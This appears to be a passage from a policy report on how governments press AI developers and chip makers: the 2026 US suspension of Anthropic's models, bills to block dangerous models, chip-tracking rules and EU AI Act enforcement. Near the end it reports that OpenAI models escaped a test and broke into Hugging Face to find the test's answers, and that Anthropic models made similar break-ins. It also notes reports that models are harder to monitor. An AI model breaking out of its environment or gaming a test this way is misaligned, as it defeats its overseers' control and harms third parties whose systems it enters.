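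The NSA's loss of access to Mythos looks avoidable. Its staff are American citizens, and the order did not bar American citizens from using the model. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted government agencies and the Anthropic employees who kept the model running, and it could have done so on the first day. Either the officials who wrote the letter didn't know who in government was using Mythos, or they thought the agencies could manage without it for a while.

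The order mostly hurt companies and users outside government. Anthropic lost nearly three weeks of sales of its best models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes the frustration of cybersecurity and technology companies at the sudden loss. Users in allied countries had to wait for a decision in Washington. Because the government lost relatively little, an order like this is a more believable threat than removing a product from every federal office, but the officials who issue it also have less incentive to be careful.

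The government's reliance on Mythos probably affected who got it back first. Agencies and large companies were on the June list, while ordinary customers waited for Fable. It is less clear whether that reliance shortened the ban. Once its agencies had Mythos again, the government could have kept Fable off the market without much harm to itself, but it lifted the remaining controls four days later.

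Other reasons explain that better. Anthropic had fixed the reported bypass, and a long ban might have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein warned in the first days. The Commerce Department's spokesman presented the quick settlement as a way to keep the country's lead in AI. No public document shows which reason mattered most.

### A statutory power to block a model

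Anthropic complained that the June order followed no statutory process, but it did not object to the government having the power to order a model off the market. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published before the order, called for legal authority to block dangerous models, with fines based on a company's global revenue.

Two of the proposals before Congress in late 2026 show what such a process might involve. A bipartisan group of House members introduced the first, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The second is a draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices before Politico revealed it on 16 October.

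| | Order of 12 June | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| How great must the danger be? | The letter gave no threshold | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
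| On what evidence? | By Anthropic's account, a verbal description of a bypass | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with reasons | Commerce's request, which Anthropic wants an independent evaluator's assessment to support |
| When can a court intervene? | As soon as someone sues | After the order becomes final, except for constitutional claims | Before the suspension begins |

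The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary begin with a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it. Before issuing it, the secretary must give the company a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate to wait. The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show adequate evidence for the order and share the information behind it.

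A provisional order expires after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Each order must state what would end it. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

The June ban lasted 18 days, so Commerce could impose another ban of that length under this bill before any judge could examine the evidence. A company under such an order would be better off than Anthropic was in June, because it would get a written explanation, a hearing and a list of conditions for lifting the order. The government would also have a harder case to make, because help with a cyber weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a point Anthropic disputed in June.

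Anthropic's draft would bring in the judge much earlier. This protects a company from losing weeks of sales over weak evidence, but it leaves a dangerous model available while lawyers prepare a case about technical tests that few judges could assess alone. A judge might rule within a day in a clear emergency but could take much longer in a case like Fable's, where the experts disagreed.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft wouldn't let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill with almost the same threshold. Anthropic's draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as serious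 crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override some state AI laws. In thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the company will revise that part. The blog's author replies that the draft was never the very strong federal standard Anthropic had said should come first.

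Both proposals would stop other parts of government from blocking models. The House bill makes its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid this by giving another reason, such as espionage or a partner's links to China. The company could sue and argue that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but a court would have to determine officials' motives, as two courts did with different results in the Pentagon case.

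The House bill would fine a company up to $10 million for each day it ignored an order, or up to $450 million over the full 45 days of a provisional order. A developer that earned more than that from the model might prefer to pay. The bill's prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations are probably the stronger deterrent. Anthropic's earlier proposal to base fines on global revenue would also have dealt with this problem. A separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues would set fines of up to $20 million a day and require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu.

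Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been working on their own bill. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By September the talks had run into disagreements over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

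The Atlantic Council suggests splitting the decision within Commerce. CAISI would assess the model, and BIS could restrict it only after CAISI issued a written finding. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. The split would leave the judgement to people who know how to test models, but it could make developers more guarded with CAISI, which depends on their consent for access. The think tank therefore recommends that the thresholds for a review not depend on what companies volunteer.

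## Requiring chip makers and clouds to track advanced chips

The Commerce Department could shut down Fable within hours, but it has much less power over a chip that has already left the country. The buyer can resell the chip to someone in China or keep it and rent it to a Chinese company over the internet. Members of Congress have been trying since May 2025 to make companies track exported chips. The industry resisted, but by early December 2026 Nvidia was imposing a tracking rule on some of its customers and Congress was close to passing a law.

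### A strong hold on a company the state needs

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms. Training a large model takes buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, a state can deny people advanced chips, and calculations can be counted. Supply is also concentrated, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them. Because exporters need a licence, the government can refuse a sale before the buyer gets the chips.

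But the United States also needs Nvidia. In October 2025 Nvidia (2025) announced seven new computing systems for the national laboratories at Argonne and Los Alamos, the second of which designs nuclear weapons. The economic ties are larger. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. It also reports that the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, and that President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to take Huang back, which they did 11 days after he resigned.

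A government that wants American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide also has a diplomatic reason for caution, because it wants Nvidia to sell abroad. The original tracking bill, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), opens by endorsing that aim and stating that supplying chips to allies fosters goodwill.

A threat to stop all of Nvidia's exports would therefore be hard to believe. Tracking is a much smaller demand. It allows legal sales to continue, costs the company little and applies only to chips abroad, so it doesn't put the government's own supply at risk.

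### How chips reach China

Smuggling often begins with a legal sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

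Estimates of the scale of smuggling vary. *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Mulligan, 2025) estimates it at tens of thousands of chips a year. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026 the company had softened its position slightly. According to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

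In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A headline carried by Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* puts the alleged trade at $2.5 billion and mentions fake servers.

### Timing a signal

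Location verification means confirming which country a chip is in. GPS is a poor way to do it, because the signals don't reliably get through data-centre walls and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends timing a signal instead:

1. The chip holds a secret digital key that identifies it.
2. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message and starts a clock.
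3. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and halves the round-trip time to get the one-way time.
5. The server converts that time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. If T is the one-way time in milliseconds, the chip can be no more than D kilometres from the server, where

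D = 200 × T.

IAPS works through an example with real network timings. A Japanese company buys a chip and says it is in Tokyo. A signal between the chip and the nearest landmark, in Osaka, takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. The chip is therefore within 933 kilometres of Osaka, so it is implausible that it is in China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a data centre in Shanghai, the signal would take about 24.24 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka, an area that includes much of China as well as Japan.

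A chip in its declared location could give the second result if it had a bad connection, so the result doesn't prove that the chip is in China. Shanghai is only about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, and the signal takes so long because internet traffic is slow and makes detours. The test can clear a chip, but a failure needs further investigation.

If officials treat every slow chip as unverified, a smuggler can fool the check only by speeding the signal up, for example by leasing "dark fibre", spare cable that avoids the traffic and detours of the public internet. A perfectly direct cable from Shanghai to Osaka would carry the signal in about 6.8 milliseconds. That would be too slow if officials cleared only chips that responded within 5 milliseconds, but fast enough if they allowed 10 milliseconds so that legitimate chips on slow networks could pass. At the prices IAPS quotes for leased fibre,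 a line that long would cost between $85,000 and $1.3 million a month, which someone hiding a billion dollars' worth of chips could afford, though an undersea route might cost more.

Radio and laser links are faster still, because light covers 300 kilometres a millisecond in a vacuum. If officials used that speed in the formula, no chip could be farther away than the calculated limit. But the limit for the chip that really is in Tokyo would grow to about 1,400 kilometres, just far enough to include Shanghai. IAPS thinks this stricter version might fail to clear more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are. A landmark server in Tokyo would solve the problem there, so how well the test works depends heavily on where the servers are.

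A smuggler can also attack the equipment. Someone who took control of a third of the landmarks could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 kilometres, according to research that IAPS cites. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that a person with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A computer in a permitted country could then presumably answer in the chip's place. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware, which worked in up to 100% of cases in small tests.

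IAPS estimated that a network of a few dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to install and run for several years. Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the reported value of the smuggled chips.

### Inspections and sworn statements

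An inspector can see what a timed signal can't, such as whether a server has been opened or whose name is on the door. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls site visits effective but too expensive to use routinely. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies that pass inspections by showing replica servers that don't work while the real chips are elsewhere. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that "periodic" visits give a dishonest buyer time to prepare, and that nuclear inspectors also make surprise visits for this reason.

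Another option is a sworn statement from the company that runs the chips. This works best when the company has a lot to lose in the United States. The June 2026 version of the tracking bill, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), accepts statements from American companies, their subsidiaries or others that Commerce considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries must also show that they control the chips continuously, including during repair and disposal. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that timed signals were cheaper than inspections or sworn statements.

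| Check | What it can establish | How a buyer could evade it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed signal | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Steal its key, use a faster link or take over landmarks | Low per chip once the network exists |
| Site inspection | Certain machines were in the building that day | Show replicas, or bring chips back before the visit | High, mainly staff and travel |
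| Remote video | The same, with less certainty | Stage the scene or fake the video | Lower than a visit |
| Sworn statement | A named company vouches for the chips | Lie, or deceive the person who signs | The company's own checks and record-keeping |

The checks work better together. A buyer may get away with faking one chip's signal, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* points out that a large data centre would have to fake signals for thousands of chips without a mistake. Inspectors could then focus on sites with odd readings.

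### Locating a chip does not disable it

If an advanced chip is smuggled to Shenzhen, the government can prosecute the people who sold it and block further sales to the buyer, but it can't switch the chip off.

Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters before the bill came out that chips without a proper licence should not be able to start up (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). The 2025 bill only asked Commerce to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work, and the June 2026 text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch. Foster plans to propose operating licences again in 2027.

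The case against a kill switch is serious. Anyone who learned to trigger it could shut down hospitals or banks that bought their chips legally, and foreign governments might not want to run important systems on hardware that the US government could turn off. Nvidia says its chips contain no such switch. Tracking creates less risk, but some critics object to it too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for phones with built-in government access to encrypted calls. Almost nobody adopted it. The comparison seems stretched, since a timed signal reveals a chip's rough location but none of the data on it. Still, any new software can bring new flaws.

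### The Chip Security Act, from May 2025 to December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025. A bipartisan group of House members followed with a House bill six days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). That July, trade associations wrote to the House, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first.

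Later versions of the bill were less strict. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee added audits and company certifications as alternatives to timed signals, and by the end of August an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) had doubled the deadline.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it |
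| Deadline for the rule | 180 days | One year |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Changes to hardware | Not ruled out | No duty to require them for location checks |
| Waiver | None | Possible if tracking unduly burdens American competitiveness and Commerce finds that further conditions apply |

The waiver gives chip makers a reason to keep lobbying after the law passes. To use it, Commerce must also find that tracking is inconsistent with national security and that its existing powers can't deal with the volume of untracked foreign chips. It must send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days in advance. These conditions are demanding, but Commerce itself decides whether the companies have met them.

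In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill again, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, a week after the Super Micro indictment. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* lists the vote as 42–0, though Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote.

The industry's claim was weak even then. Nvidia had acknowledged by May 2025 that sending limited location data would be technically feasible, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Engineers had a working demonstration on its H100 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* notes that Google's parent company reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips in its data centres. The associations wanted proof "at a global deployment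 scale" but opposed the deployment that would supply it. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety laws, called this a Catch-22. The associations had a better point about determined smugglers, since nobody has tested these systems at scale against people trying hard to cheat.

Nvidia was apparently less doubtful in private. Foster said in November that its representatives had reacted to the proposal with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill, and he said Nvidia put nothing in writing. The company did not respond to requests for confirmation. But Foster's account fits what Nvidia had said publicly in 2025 and what it did next.

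On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers install the free software on their servers, and it sends data from them to Nvidia. It can confirm the identity and location of chips when officials carry out an audit. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

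The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia hasn't said how many it has sold altogether. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia also didn't give the rule a start date, list the chips it covers or state a penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that cryptographic proof of a chip's identity works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes the older H100s, which vendors have sold openly in Shenzhen. The rule may also miss shell companies that plan to vanish, since they are unlikely to call themselves neoclouds.

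Congress has been attaching the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century and contains military spending that Trump wants. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in that package. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the chip measures needed from individual lawmakers, according to the Bloomberg reporter Eastland. Both chambers still had to pass the final text, which leaders had not yet released.

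### Why a similar bill failed in 2025

A year earlier, Congress had removed another chip measure from the defence bill. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it, with White House support. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the measure, told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. In 2025, Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, but he told Banks he didn't remember saying so.

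Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is tougher. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. According to The Standard, the bill would also give Congress more say over changes to export rules, which Commerce can now make largely alone. The defence package also includes the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Negotiators softened that bill slightly so that companies such as the Dutch equipment maker ASML could still service restricted machines with American permission.

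The difference between the two years has little to do with technology. Engineers could build a tracking system in 2025, and neither the GAIN AI Act nor the AI Overwatch Act depends on one. The government hasn't become less dependent on Nvidia either, as the $1 trillion fall and Trump's calls to the board show.

Nvidia came to depend less on China. In late 2025 it was lobbying for permission to sell its H200 there. A year later it had stopped those shipments and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Because Nvidia no longer expects these sales, a ban on them costs it less than the GAIN AI Act would have.

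Politics probably mattered most. The scandal made it awkward for Nvidia to oppose security rules, and the midterms gave both chambers to Democrats promising investigations. The White House was no longer simply helping the company, and had added language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act without endorsing the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. But the committee had approved the tracking bill seven months before the scandal, so lawmakers of both parties already wanted it. The scandal seems to have weakened their opponents more than it changed their minds.

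The timing of Nvidia's announcement supports the same conclusion. Fleet Intelligence had existed for about a year, but Nvidia began requiring some customers to use it three days before Huang had to testify in public, when refusing to do so would have hurt the company most.

### Clouds as gatekeepers

A Chinese company can rent time on an advanced chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one. Location verification won't detect this, because the chip is where its export licence requires it to be. Only the cloud provider can see who the customer is.

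The Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clear authority over such rentals, passed the House but stalled in the Senate. Nvidia warned in July that the act could have "a material impact on our business". In mid-November, Commerce issued an interim rule requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, Nvidia responded by stopping shipments to the four Asian countries. It also told neoclouds to limit Chinese clients to 49% of their business. Nvidia now says it will apply the new rules worldwide, and it wants Congress to give them a firmer legal basis.

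The rule uses control over shipments of physical chips as leverage over cloud services. Commerce may struggle to prove that renting out a chip is an export, for much the same reasons as with Fable, but it can easily stop the next shipment from leaving. The threat is believable because the cloud provider needs more chips to grow, and American agencies lose nothing directly if Commerce refuses them.

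A cloud provider has to check its customers to be a useful gatekeeper. Ansari describes "know your customer" rules, modelled on those for banks, under which a provider would find out who owns a company, who runs it and what it wants the computing power for. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power and network use, with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody was trying to hide the training.

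A customer can get around a reporting threshold by splitting its work among several clouds. Suppose each cloud has to report anyone who uses a million chip-hours. A company that needs 1.2 million could buy 300,000 from each of four clouds, and none of them would report it. Training one model across several data centres is slower and harder, which makes splitting less attractive, but the only complete solution is for someone to add up the clouds' records. Competing companies would then have to hand over information about their customers.

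Some of the burden falls on honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Commerce could reward buyers for accepting tracking by loosening export rules for chips that carry it, an option the June 2026 text calls for it to consider.

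President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, tried a similar exchange on a much larger scale. It sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. According to a White House statement reposted by The FPS Review, the aim was to put "critical security and trust standards" in place as other countries built up their AI industries. Cloud companies could ship chips to many middle-tier countries without a separate licence for each order if they met standards based on FedRAMP's strictest level and kept most of their AI computing power in the United States and its closest allies.

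That would have given cloud providers a strong commercial reason to improve their security, without the government withdrawing anything its own agencies used. It would also have shown dozens of friendly countries that the US government ranked them below others. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before the exchange could be tested.

### Few investigators for many chips

BIS, Commerce's export-control office, has to enforce all this. Transformer described BIS's resources as extremely constrained, and CSET's *Supply Chains* mentions a Bloomberg article on how the office's staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks could slow American efforts to export more AI chips. BIS now also has to handle licences for five more countries and, if the defence bill passes, write the tracking rule within a year.

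A shipment of 10,000 chips fills about 1,250 servers, at eight chips each. An inspector who spent five minutes on each server would need roughly two and a half working weeks on site. Checking the 100,000 chips that Fleet Intelligence covers would take the same person about six months, and the checks would then have to be repeated because chips can move. The Super Micro and Megaspeed investigations, which involve company records and witnesses in several countries, need far more time than these checks.

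Tracking would help inspectors decide where to look, but only if it didn't produce too many false alarms. If a test failed to clear 1% of 100,000 chips, officials would have to account for 1,000 of them. If it failed to clear half, as IAPS fears for the strictest version, they would have to account for 50,000 and would probably start ignoring the results. Rewards for informants could also help, and a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would encourage people to report smuggling.

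More staff would not remove every obstacle to enforcement. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed once employed the woman at the centre of the Huang scandal. Nvidia's legal team then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed says it obeys export law. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia holdings linked to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family affected his decisions. Commerce restricted exports to Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, about a year after it handed over the case and less than four weeks after the newspaper's first story about Huang.

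## Pressing a supplier based in another country

A government that imports AI depends on both the supplier and the supplier's home government. Either can cut off the product, and the home government can retaliate when foreign regulators penalise its companies. The importing government can still put pressure on the supplier, for example by fining it or restricting its access to the market. But the supplier has to obey its home government, even when its foreign customers want something else.

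Nearly every state that wants to press a leading AI supplier would be dealing with one based in another country. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked foundation models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

### What allies lost in June 2026

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, customers abroad who used the models through a large cloud platform also lost access, because the order bound Anthropic regardless of which platform carried its models. Some businesses had built the models into their operations, and their work stopped mid-task. Most had no claim under their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski add that ordinary plans for a supplier's failure had not covered a legally required withdrawal that the supplier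 couldn't reverse.

Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By then, American organisations had been using Mythos for about two months to find flaws in their own software.

Foreign partners also waited longer to regain access to Mythos. The June exemption covered only American institutions, and when Fable returned to general sale, Anthropic was still working out with the US government which foreign partners could use Mythos. A spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. There is no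 public evidence that this protest shortened the ban.

The economic harm was probably small. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) argued a week into the ban that other models could do most of the same work, and that European public services had not yet built much on American models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir considered comparable to Fable, was still available in June, but it is also American. Buying from a second American developer protects a European agency against a dispute with the first, but not against a US government order that covers both.

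Shamir made an exception for cyber defence, where having the best model matters more. Defenders who obey the law have to wait for permission to use a banned model, while attackers may lose little from the ban because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights) and train away its safeguards. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, took the opposite view, saying Europe was "better off without these models" because they were dangerous and poorly safeguarded. But keeping them out of Europe wouldn't have kept them away from attackers elsewhere.

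### When the home government joins the dispute

In the earlier calculation, a government carries out a sanction if enforcement is worth more than the disruption it causes, or V > D. A sanction against a foreign supplier has another possible cost, which is retaliation by the supplier's home government. If the expected cost of retaliation is R, the condition becomes

V > D + R.

Suppose a regulator values enforcing a security rule at €300 million (all figures here are invented). A fine would not disrupt anything, so D is zero. But officials see a 20% chance that the supplier's home government will respond with tariffs that cost local exporters €2 billion. R is then €400 million, so the fine is no longer worth imposing. A supplier that knows this can ignore the rule. The exporters, who may be in unrelated industries such as cars or cheese, will also lobby their own government to leave the supplier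 alone.

Barring a supplier from the market is a bigger threat than a fine. A developer with €50 billion in annual sales, a fifth of them in Europe, would lose €10 billion in sales a year if it were barred, while the AI Act's largest fine for a model developer would cost it €1.5 billion. But European businesses would also lose the product, so D rises along with the pressure on the supplier. A small country acting alone gets little leverage from either threat.

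Joint purchasing would help small countries, because ten governments that each spend €50 million a year are a €500 million customer if they negotiate together. Shamir suggests that European states work with Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea on common procurement standards, and perhaps pool their buying as several governments did for the Eurofighter jet. Agreeing on the terms would be difficult, and the supplier will find out if one member would drop a security condition for a lower price.

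Shamir also wants Europe to build data centres quickly and rent them to American developers, which are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, had agreed by May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at xAI's Colossus site. A company that needs European electricity and European customers has a reason to stay on good terms with Europe. A reader commenting under the essay makes the good objection that the June order applied to the company and would have done so wherever its servers were. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly concede that Commerce imposed a cut-off even though foreign sales make one expensive for American developers.

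Importing states have some leverage over Washington itself, because the American industry depends on a chip supply chain that runs through the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But withholding chipmaking equipment would be an extreme step. It would hurt those countries' own exporters and eventually reduce the supply of chips they want to buy.

### The AI Act's duties and powers

The EU has the most developed rules for foreign model developers. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model (the Act's term for a foundation model) in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

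Developers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are building such a model, and must assess and reduce risks such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over the model. They must also have the model tested by outside experts, monitor it after release and report serious incidents.

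These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor (2026)). The percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Most of these steps let European users keep the product, and the Commission can threaten a mild step before a more severe one.

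Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it. Meta declined, and Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that refuses the code must still obey the law, so Meta has to satisfy the AI Office in some other way. It is free to argue about what the law requires, but it has no agreed method of showing that it complies.

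### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports.

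By then the office had a serious case to look into. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models, to find the test's answers. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall.

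The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their AI agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

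On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

A formal case would have to settle whether the Act applies. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and the break-ins happened during tests. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that experts think the Act doesn't cover the break-ins, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Act's wording favors the companies. But if they are right, European law doesn't cover a model while its developers are deliberately running it without safeguards, even if it attacks a European company.

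The office is also small. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Civil-society groups warned in November that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to strengthen its ability to check these declarations. Relying on companies for information also weakened American reviewers, and the EU has the added problem that the developers' staff and records are mostly on another continent.

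### American trade threats

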